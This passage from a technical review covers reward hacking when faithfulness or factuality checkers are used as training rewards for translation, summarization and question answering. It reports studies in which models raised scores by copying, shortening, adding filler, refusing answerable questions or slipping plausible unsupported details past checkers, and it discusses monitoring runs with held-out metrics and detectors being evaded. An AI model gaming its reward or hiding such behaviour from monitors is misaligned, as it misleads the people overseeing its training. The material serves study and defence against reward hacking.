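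WALAR gives one score to the whole translation, so the training signal doesn't identify the added words. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses xCOMET to mark errors and assigns each word a reward based on error severity. If xCOMET marked "1962 gebaute" as an error, the penalty would apply only to those words. The method improved translation quality in both automatic and human evaluations, but it wouldn't penalize an addition that xCOMET misses.

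### Rewards that go out of date

Reward models trained specifically for translation can also reward additions. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate informal Chinese video subtitles into English. Its reward model learned to score GPT-4o's translations higher than Qwen's translations from before this training, and distinguished the two 99.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues report that a translation model's reward kept rising during reinforcement learning, but its translations ended up worse than those from a model that imitated GPT-4o. They found that the model translated text that didn't exist in the source and received high scores for it. Translation length showed no significant abnormality, so a length check would probably have missed the problem.

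The researchers blame a change in the translation model's outputs. The reward model had been trained only on GPT-4o's translations and the untrained model's mistakes, so it could misjudge new mistakes that appeared during training. The gap between the trained model and the stronger translations first narrowed and then widened by GPT-4o's judgment, while the reward model's scores kept improving. The researchers also used no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting behavior.

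Their method, RIVAL, updates the reward model between rounds of training. It collects the translator's latest outputs, trains the reward model to distinguish them from stronger translations, and then trains the translator again. The table shows results for the subtitles, with GPT-4o rating accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Model | Accuracy | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.03 |
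| Imitation of GPT-4o | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |

Accuracy improved in the second round and fell in the third, even though COMETKiwi kept rising. Li and colleagues think comparisons alone leave the model too much freedom. They also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores on a separate set of mostly formal texts, and this tied it more closely to the wording of reference translations. English-to-Chinese BLEU then rose from 34.8 to 39.4 over the three rounds, whereas it had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1 without this change.

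Neither result shows whether RIVAL removed the additions. Li and colleagues didn't count them, and they instructed GPT-4o not to lower the accuracy score for logically reasonable additions. A translation could therefore include a plausible invented detail and still get the full accuracy score.

### Metric interference

Checking a translator with a metric other than the training reward seems an obvious precaution, but related metrics can share the same bias. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained a small model for English-to-Chinese translation with two different rewards, COMETKiwi alone or COMETKiwi combined with BLEU:

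| Reward | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 69.75 | 76.92 | 24.32 |
| COMETKiwi and BLEU | 65.05 | 72.10 | 36.27 |

xCOMET, which was not part of either reward, agreed with COMETKiwi that the first model was better, while BLEU strongly favored the second. BLEU also penalizes correct translations with different wording, and it was part of the second reward, so its verdict isn't neutral either. These scores can't show which model added more content.

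Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They studied it without reinforcement learning, by generating 20 translations of each sentence and using a metric to choose the best one. When they used COMET to choose English-to-Chinese translations, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Scores on COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

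Results differed between sentences, which the averages didn't show. COMET and a metric based on overlapping characters changed in the same direction for about 63% of sentences. For roughly a third, COMET's score rose while the other metric's fell. Choosing translations with BLEURT instead also distorted COMET's scores, but less. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

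LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected the Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Using an LLM judge therefore does not avoid interference if the same model helped select the output.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns how a metric's scores normally relate to those of several other metrics, using translators that weren't optimized for that metric. It then estimates an optimized translator's score on that metric from its scores on the others. On data from a 2024 translation competition, MintAdjust ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. But if none of the other metrics penalizes a plausible added clause, the adjusted score probably won't either.

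## What happens when a faithfulness metric becomes the reward

If graders reward unsupported additions because they don't check the source, a developer could use a faithfulness metric as the grader. Training would then discourage the additions that the metric detects. But a generator can also raise its score without making its own statements more reliable. Experiments have revealed five such escapes:

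| Escape | What it could look like for the bridge notice |
|---|---|
| Copying | A summary that repeats the notice's sentences word for word |
| Shortening | "The Harbour Bridge closed on Monday" and nothing else |
| Filler | "Bridges carry traffic over water", if the checker accepts evidence from the web |
| Refusing | "I can't tell from the notice", in reply to a question that the notice answers |
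| Fooling the checker | "The bridge, built in 1962, closed on Monday", if the checker overlooks the date |

A model can eliminate unsupported claims by copying the source, shortening its outputs or refusing to answer, but these changes can also make its outputs less useful. A higher faithfulness score alone therefore doesn't show that the outputs improved.

### An entailment reward for summaries

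In an early experiment from 2023, Roit and colleagues at Google used entailment as the reward for summarizing XSum articles. They started with T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate XSum's reference summaries and their many additions. The large NLI model from *TRUE* compared each article with the whole summary. For a complete summary, the reward was

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

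Here x is the article, y the summary, π the generator and π_ref the model it started from. The first term grows with the probability that the article entails the summary. The second penalizes drift from π_ref and on average equals the usual KL penalty, and α sets the balance between the two. Raising the entailment probability from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 2.3 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 adds only 0.6. Most of the reward therefore comes from removing errors that the classifier confidently rejects.

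Roit and colleagues trained two versions of their model, one with a weak drift penalty (α = 0.1) and one with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2). The weak-penalty version also sampled more varied summaries during training, so the penalty may not explain all the differences between them. As a check, the researchers used the question-answering metric Q², which was not part of the reward, and had three people rate each of 100 summaries.

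| Measure | Before | Weak penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed summaries (the trained metric) | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Q² | 41.1 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| Human ratings: article supports the summary | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Human ratings: summary has the key information | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Summary words that appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

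Q² scores and the raters' judgments both confirmed the gain, but the metric used as the reward overstated the relative improvement. On that metric, the share of unfaithful summaries fell from 36% to 5%, a reduction of 85%. According to the raters, it fell from 73% to 43%, a reduction of 40%. The metric undercounted unfaithful summaries by about 37 percentage points before training and 38 afterwards.

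Using the same classifier only to clean the training data helped much less. Roit and colleagues removed the 40% of XSum examples that failed the entailment test and trained a model to imitate the summaries in the rest. The raters judged 31.3% of the model's summaries to be supported.

With the weak penalty, the summaries became 18% shorter and shared more words with the articles, but the model did not copy long passages. A measure close to the average length of a copied passage rose only from 0.8 to 1.0 tokens.

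Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the stronger-penalty version whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13 it had used a broader description, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". These changes lose information, but leaving out a doubtful detail can improve a one-sentence summary, and the raters found the new summaries more concise and more likely to contain the key points.

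The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries too much. They shrank to half the length of the references while the entailment score rose, which Roit and colleagues describe as hacking the reward. Under the same settings, the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length. The drift penalty may have restrained the smallest model less because a weak starting model doesn't assign much lower probabilities to uninformative summaries than to informative ones.

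The same study compared entailment training with training on human preferences. On Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 94.6% of the summaries from the preference-trained model that Stiennon's team had released, and 94.1% of those from a model trained by imitation. The two models' Q² scores were also almost equal, but the preference-trained model's summaries were longer, at 37 tokens compared with 28. A model trained with the entailment reward had 99.4% of its summaries accepted, at a length of 27 tokens.

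This comparison gives no sign that training on human preferences made the summaries less faithful. But the imitation model was Roit's own, not the one the preference training started from, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences.

### Copying

Copying was a much bigger problem when models wrote longer answers from retrieved passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck marked as supported. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes this test. On the question-answering dataset ASQA, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself failed 3.7 times as often as those it copied. In another dataset with human labels, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

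If s_c and s_a are the pass rates of copied and self-written sentences, and ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, then the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

Suppose 94% of sentences copied from the source pass the faithfulness check, compared with 78% of sentences the model writes itself. A model that copies nothing scores 0.78. It can raise its score to 0.86 by copying half its sentences, without making the ones it writes any more reliable.

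The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, first with this reward alone and then with a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. They counted a sentence as empty if the checker would accept it given only the question. For example, "The bridge closed" would be an empty sentence in an answer to "Why did the bridge close?" Exact match measures whether an answer contains the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
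|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Without a penalty, the model got an almost perfect score by copying a few words and writing little else. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, which may partly explain why Roit's summarizers copied so little. But under that penalty, refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and less informative. With the copying penalty, the model refused nearly two thirds of the questions.

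GRPO contributes to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. Pham and colleagues examined the sentences whose probability a GRPO update would change. The update would raise the probability of 75.5% of the useful, supported sentences, but also of 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

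1. Fewer than half of its words lie in exact matches of five or more words with the passages.
2. The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it from the passages, with more credit for higher confidence.

The method then compares the sentence with every other sentence in the eight answers to the same question. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last, so training never directly reinforces it.

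Pham and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, using a judge from a different model family than the checker. At the median, the error rate among self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found that 33.2% of the sentences were unsupported before training and 24.8% after. Two LLM judges rated the new answers about as good as the starting model's. Neither judge preferred any of the other trained models to the starting model.

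The method gives no reward for refusing to answer, so the trained models refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer and refusing was the better response. The copying test compares exact words, so a close paraphrase can pass it. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

### Short answers and profitable guesses

As a reward, claim precision favors short answers, because one safe claim is enough for a perfect score. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Meta found that optimizing only for factuality made answers much shorter and less detailed. Their questions had no source document, and VeriScore checked the claims against web search results.

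Li and colleagues at Baidu measured this trade-off with Qwen2.5-14B, also on open questions. When the factual part of the reward came only from a model that estimated whether each claim was true, precision on one benchmark rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, which measures how many supported facts an answer contains, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons. When the researchers gave half the weight of the factual reward to a checklist of verified facts, precision was lower, at 55.2%, but recall was 68.1% and the judge preferred the trained model on both of those other benchmarks.

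Chen's team at Meta also tried to reward detail. For an answer with T claims, of which the evidence supports S, their reward is

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+S)+\mu\,w$$

The first term is a smoothed version of precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the third term, w is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

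Amatya and colleagues point out that dividing by T + 1 instead of T already favors detail. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98.

This formula also determines when a guess pays. Suppose the generator could add one more claim, which the checker would accept with probability p. Considering only the precision term, the addition raises the expected reward if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2}>\frac{S}{T+1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{S}{T+1}$$

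Adding a guessed claim raises an answer's expected precision score only if the claim's chance of being accepted as supported is higher than the current score. If 30 of 40 claims are supported, the guess needs a better than 75% chance. If only 10 of 40 are supported, anything above 25% is enough, so much less likely guesses can raise the expected reward when the answer is already poor.

The bonus for detail lowers the bar further:

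$$p>\frac{S/(T+1)}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\,\ln\frac{S+2}{S+1}}$$

For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the required probability falls from 73% to 72% when λ is 0.01, and to 65% when λ is 0.1.

The same calculation applies if the checker uses a source document instead of the web, with p as the chance that it wrongly accepts an unsupported addition. Output A, the faithful bridge summary, has three supported claims out of three and scores 0.75. One of the detectors that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepts about a third of unsupported claims on average, so a typical addition would lower the expected score. But if the checker accepted invented construction dates nine times in ten, adding such a date would raise the expected score. Training would favor the kinds of additions the checker accepts most often.

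The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six benchmarks, show what each part of the reward contributed. GPT-4o chose between the trained model's answers and the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
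| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The factuality reward in the early experiments made answers less detailed, but the smoothed precision reward did not. Among the models trained with the relevance term, those given a larger bonus for detail made more unsupported claims, as the calculation predicts. Precision hardly changed, because they also made more supported claims. Chen and colleagues chose the reward without the detail bonus for their main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the starting model, and GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly more often. The researchers used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, and had no human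 ratings.

### Filler claims

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o liked its answers least. The Meta researchers looked more closely and found that the model had added general statements that had little to do with the question. Precision doesn't detect this problem because the statements were correct.

They had seen an extreme case in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

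The evidence supports such statements, but they don't address the request. Amatya and colleagues call them filler claims. In the formula for guessing, S/(T + 1) is always below one, so adding a claim that the checker is certain to accept always raises the reward, even without a bonus for detail.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Chen's reward, 36% of its biographies contained filler, and biographies with more filler earned more reward. In an earlier run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez and wrote that it might have no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Even when restored, the relevance term could add at most 0.1 to an answer's reward, too little to outweigh a long list of safe claims.

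It is less clear that training caused the filler. Among the methods that produced long answers, the share of biographies containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, with the model trained with Chen's reward at the low end. That model averaged about 1.1 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On a set of general questions, however, the trained model averaged 4.4 and the untrained one 4.0. The reward clearly favors filler, but the model did not learn to write consistently more of it in this short training run.

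The counts are also probably too high. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that only 55% of the claims the automatic test had labeled irrelevant actually were.

Limiting the evidence to a source document would exclude general facts about bridges or immigration law, but a model could still use irrelevant parts of the source. If someone asks when the Harbour Bridge closed, "Buses are using North Road" is supported but doesn't help answer the question.

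### Rewards for avoiding contradictions

One way to stop rewarding filler is to grade the whole answer pass or fail. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieved web documents for each question and had a language model look for contradictions between them and the answer. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise. An extra claim can't raise this reward but can lower it to 0, which removes the incentive to guess or add filler.

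In tests with Qwen3-8B, the binary reward lowered the average share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%, but also reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, that score only fell to 53.9. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the model had mostly dropped wrong claims.

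However, the binary reward does not encourage detail, because an answer with almost no information contradicts nothing and earns full reward. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

A refusal also earns full reward. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. These refusals were mostly useful, because the model would otherwise have got most of those questions wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

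This method has a serious gap as a reward for faithfulness because it penalizes only contradictions. If the bridge notice were the only evidence, Output B would earn full reward, since the notice contradicts neither the construction date nor the traffic figure. To discourage unsupported additions, the checker would have to require support for every claim.

A model can also learn to refuse nearly every question. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives two points for a correct answer, one for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct earns 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. In four training runs, the model was refusing 97% to 100% of the questions by the end. In a fifth, which used the published settings and included a preliminary imitation stage, it almost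 never refused.

An accuracy metric that leaves out refusals can rise even as a model gives fewer correct answers. Amatya found this with KnowRL's released model on 500 questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the share of questions it refused rose from 10% to 93% and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods for improving factuality. None reproduced in full, though some parts did. *FLAME*'s training made biographies more accurate, but the model was less helpful than reported. The released *FactAlign* model scored 2.7 points above its starting model, while a version retrained without part of the original data scored 2.6 points below it. No method brought a substantial improvement when tested on a common benchmark with the same starting model.

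When Amatya's team trained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 points in the original paper. But they ran only 400 of about 3,700 training steps and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They note that this result is weak evidence about the method at its full training budget. They also trained each model only once on the common benchmark. They wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released materials. By the time of publication, only the team behind a method called FAITH had replied, and it supplied some missing data.

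*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, found clearer gains when it trained models with the VeriScore reward and the binary one. It reports VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with coverage:

| Starting model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

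*Only Say What You Know* uses these rewards as baselines for its own method, which did better. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the rewards can work on the model family that Amatya and colleagues used, but the results for the two smaller Qwen models suggest that they don't always transfer.

Whether training appears to work also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The model trained with Chen's reward scored slightly below its starting model with web evidence, but significantly above it with Wikipedia.

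Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, split evenly between claims VeriScore had accepted and claims it had rejected. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances in this sample were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. As a reward, a checker like this would often penalize claims that the evidence supports. A generator could respond by keeping to facts that are easy to look up.

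### Fooling the checker

For unsupported additions, wrong acceptances matter more than wrong rejections. After Roit's entailment training, a majority of raters still judged 39 of 100 summaries unfaithful. In 28 of them the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role that the article didn't contain. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job.

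The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not penalize them. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relied partly on prior knowledge rather than the article. They did not count such additions in the starting model's output, so the generator may have been making them before this training rather than learning them from the reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a clearer case of a generator exploiting its verifier. When the researchers replaced the verifier's binary verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the generator learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly. A generator gains less from small changes in style when the verdict is binary.

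Newer rewards for tasks with given evidence are meant to check faithfulness more precisely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search models trained only for correct answers did not always reason faithfully from the documents they retrieved. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* therefore rewards each reasoning step separately. It reports better results on open-book questions, though it measures them partly with an LLM judge.

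*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores individual facts within the reasoning. It also estimates how far to trust each of the checker's verdicts. It removes the evidence sentences most similar to the claim, runs the checker again and measures how much the score changes. If a verdict stays the same without those sentences, the checker may have relied on prior knowledge or irrelevant text. In a pilot study with HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck, verdicts whose scores changed more were more often correct.

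The method converts this change into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{\tau}\right)$$

Δ is the change in the score, m is the median change in a calibration set, and τ controls how sharply the weight rises. A verdict with a low weight has little influence on training. If a checker accepted "The bridge was built in 1962" from memory, removing sentences from the notice would hardly change the checker's score, so the addition would earn little reward.

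But the formula treats a correct rejection of the claim the same way. The notice contains nothing about the bridge's age, so there is no key sentence to remove. The score stays low, Δ is close to zero, and the weight is at most about one half. The words "built in 1962" then get much of their credit from the whole answer, so training may still make them more likely if the rest of the answer is good.

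## Using a faithfulness metric as an alarm during training

A developer can also compute a faithfulness metric during training without rewarding the model for it. Because the model isn't trained to satisfy this held-out metric, a change in the score is more likely to reflect a real change in faithfulness. The developer can use the metric as an alarm by setting a threshold in advance and pausing or reviewing the run when the score crosses it.

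The evidence for this idea is mostly indirect. The most detailed detection experiments use math problems, medical advice, instruction following and general chat, and they don't count additions that a source text doesn't support.

### Setting up a tripwire

For a summarizer, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose a few hundred source documents, write the instructions for summarizing them, and keep both out of the training data.
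2. Before training, have the starting model summarize each document several times. Split the summaries into claims and check every claim against its document alone, without a web search.
3. Record two baselines, the share of claims that the checker flags as unsupported and the number of flagged claims per summary.
4. Set a threshold for each, and decide what will happen if a score crosses it.
5. At every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), repeat the measurement with the same documents, sampling settings and checker.
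6. If a score crosses its threshold, have people compare the flagged claims with the documents.

When summaries grow longer, the number of unsupported claims can rise while their share of all claims stays the same. If the model drops half of its supported claims and keeps its unsupported ones, the share rises even though the model has added nothing new.

Reviewers can also delete the confirmed additions and rescore the summaries to test whether the training grader rewarded the additions. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a related method, Evaluator Stress Tests, which makes controlled changes to a model's outputs during training.

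Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used a similar alarm on math problems. They trained a small model with GRPO, using a language model's verdict on whether each answer was correct as the only reward. Some of the judge models accepted worthless answers, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". Every 10 training steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice, and the researchers counted the worthless answers of each type that the judge accepted. They recorded exploitation when a type's share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. They measured the rise instead of the level so that the judge's original errors wouldn't count as reward hacking.

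The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Lyu and colleagues could predict which type of answer it would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting model wrote that type by how often the judge accepted it. The type with the highest product came first in all 12 runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first type in only six.

A developer could use the same calculation to decide which additions to watch. Suppose the starting model adds an unsupported date to 4% of its summaries, and the grader accepts 60% of these. Suppose it also adds an unsupported cause to 10%, and the grader accepts 10% of these. Unsupported dates then earn reward in 2.4% of summaries and unsupported causes in 1%, so dates are the more likely problem. The method is untested on additions, though, and most graders of summaries give scores instead of accepting or rejecting.

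Lyu and colleagues also had to add the worthless answers to the model's earlier fine-tuning data because the original model almost never wrote them, whereas ordinary summarizers already produce unsupported additions. In several runs, a second type of worthless answer later replaced the first, so a developer should keep watching the other categories after fixing one.

### How many claims an alarm needs

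Suppose a checker flags 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. These rates are realistic. One of the detectors that Hobbs and Hinson tested flagged 67% and 11%. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, the flagged share is

$$f=0.70\,u+0.10\,(1-u)$$

The table compares a starting model with two possible results of training. The share of unsupported claims triples in both results, but in the last column training has favored additions that the checker misses.

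| | Starting model | More additions | More additions, mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of these that the checker flags | 70% | 70% | 26% |
| All claims that the checker flags | 13% | 19% | 12.4% |
| Flagged claims that are truly unsupported | 27% | 55% | 31% |
| Accepted claims that are truly unsupported | 1.7% | 5.6% | 12.7% |

In the middle column, the flagged share rises by only six percentage points. To tell such a rise from chance, a developer needs the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample. Suppose the alarm sounds when the flagged share is three standard errors above the baseline. If the developer checks n independent claims from each model, the expected rise reaches the threshold when

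$$n=\frac{9\,[\,0.13\times0.87+0.19\times0.81\,]}{(0.19-0.13)^2}\approx 670$$

Even with 670 claims per checkpoint, the alarm would sound only about half the time, because about half of the readings would fall below the threshold by chance. Catching the increase 90% of the time at a single checkpoint takes about 1,360 claims. If the unsupported share rose only from 5% to 7%, it would take about 14,700 claims just for the expected rise to reach the threshold.

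A lower threshold would need fewer claims but cause more false alarms. With 40 independent checkpoints and no real change, an alarm set at two standard errors has about a 60% chance of sounding at least once. At three standard errors, the chance is about 5%.

Claims from the same summary aren't independent, because a model that invents one detail may be more likely to invent another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct the standard error for this clustering. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Clustering that strong would require about nine times as many claims to reach the same precision.

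The correction can also be smaller. If each summary has 10 claims and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many claims, or about 1,900 instead of 670, which takes about 190 summaries.

Using the same documents at every checkpoint reduces the noise, because a document that makes unsupported additions more likely does so for both models being compared. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, then by Miller's formula, pairing the scores by document halves the variance of their difference, and with it the number of summaries needed.

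Generating several summaries of each document also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the developer needs more documents. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

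*evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that the same model's scores in two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. So a single high reading is a reason to test again before stopping an expensive run.

In the last column of the table, the checker still flags 70% of the original additions but only 4% of the new ones. The new additions replace supported claims, which the checker flags 10% of the time, so the flagged share falls to 12.4% even though the unsupported share has tripled. The alarm doesn't go off, and a larger sample wouldn't help because it would only measure the misleading decline more precisely.

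People can discover this by reviewing a random sample of the claims that the checker accepted. In a sample of 200, they would find about three unsupported claims from the starting model and about 25 from the trained model. Reviewing only the flagged claims would not reveal the change, because the share of flags that are correct stays almost the same.

### Keeping the metric out of the reward

The risk that training will favor additions a checker misses is highest when the checker's verdict is part of the reward. In Roit's entailment training, the rewarded metric improved much more than human ratings did. A metric used in the reward no longer provides independent evidence about the outputs.

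A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains the difference with an analogy. Someone who needs a French speaker can ask passersby to translate a phrase, since the first person to succeed probably speaks French. But if they advertise £1,000,000 for the translation, people who don't speak French will use ChatGPT, and a correct answer will no longer show who speaks French.

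According to the post, a weak test may not help much even when nobody trains against it. In its example, 1% of models are aligned, meaning they have the intended goals, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others. Passing then raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best faithfulness score weakens the metric in a similar way. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true flagged share of 13%, and a developer measures each on 670 independent claims. The lowest of the 20 readings would average about 10.6% by chance alone. Selection also favors checkpoints whose unsupported additions the checker misses. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that using metrics to decide when to stop training puts them under this kind of pressure.

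Using a faithfulness metric only as an alarm still involves some selection. If a developer changes the settings and restarts training every time the alarm sounds, the run that finally passes may have fewer unsupported additions or just less detectable ones. Reserving a second checker and a separate set of documents for a final test would help distinguish the two.

Research on other tasks gives mixed evidence about how quickly training spoils a detector. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva warn in *SimHack* (2026) that interventions during training give coding models an incentive to hide reward hacking from detectors. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), by contrast, two monitors that researchers had used to adjust the reward still flagged nearly all the hacking examples the researchers supplied, with few false alarms. But recognizing supplied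 examples is easier than recognizing new ones that a model has learned to disguise.

Leaving every faithfulness metric out of the reward also has a drawback, because training on a good one can reduce unsupported additions. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. For example, a developer could use an entailment model's verdicts in the reward and keep a claim-by-claim judge from a different model family as the alarm.

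### Other measurements to track

Copying, shortening, filler and refusals can also distort a metric that isn't part of the reward. Several other measurements, each with its own baseline from the starting model, can reveal how the outputs have changed:

| Change in the outputs | Likely effect on the flagged share | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies more of the source | Falls | Share of words in long exact matches |
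| It writes only the safest claims | Falls | Length and number of supported claims |
| It adds supported but irrelevant statements | Falls | Relevance to the request |
| It refuses questions that the source answers | Falls | Refusals on answerable questions |

These changes can hide an increase in additions. Suppose a typical output has 20 claims, one of them unsupported. The checker from the earlier example flags an average of 2.6 claims per output, or 13%. Training then adds two unsupported claims and 20 irrelevant sentences from the source, each containing one claim. The output now has three times as many additions, but its flagged share rises only to 14.3%. The average number of flagged claims rises from 2.6 to 6.0, and the claim count and relevance score would show why the share barely changed.

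Length alone isn't enough, as the RIVAL translation experiment showed.

### The self-internalization gap

Calling a separate judge at every checkpoint can be expensive. The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues proposed for training with rubrics, uses only the probabilities of the model in training. At each checkpoint, the model answers 300 test prompts ten times each with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds each answer with and without the rubric:

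$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

The log-probabilities are per-token averages, so long answers don't dominate. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

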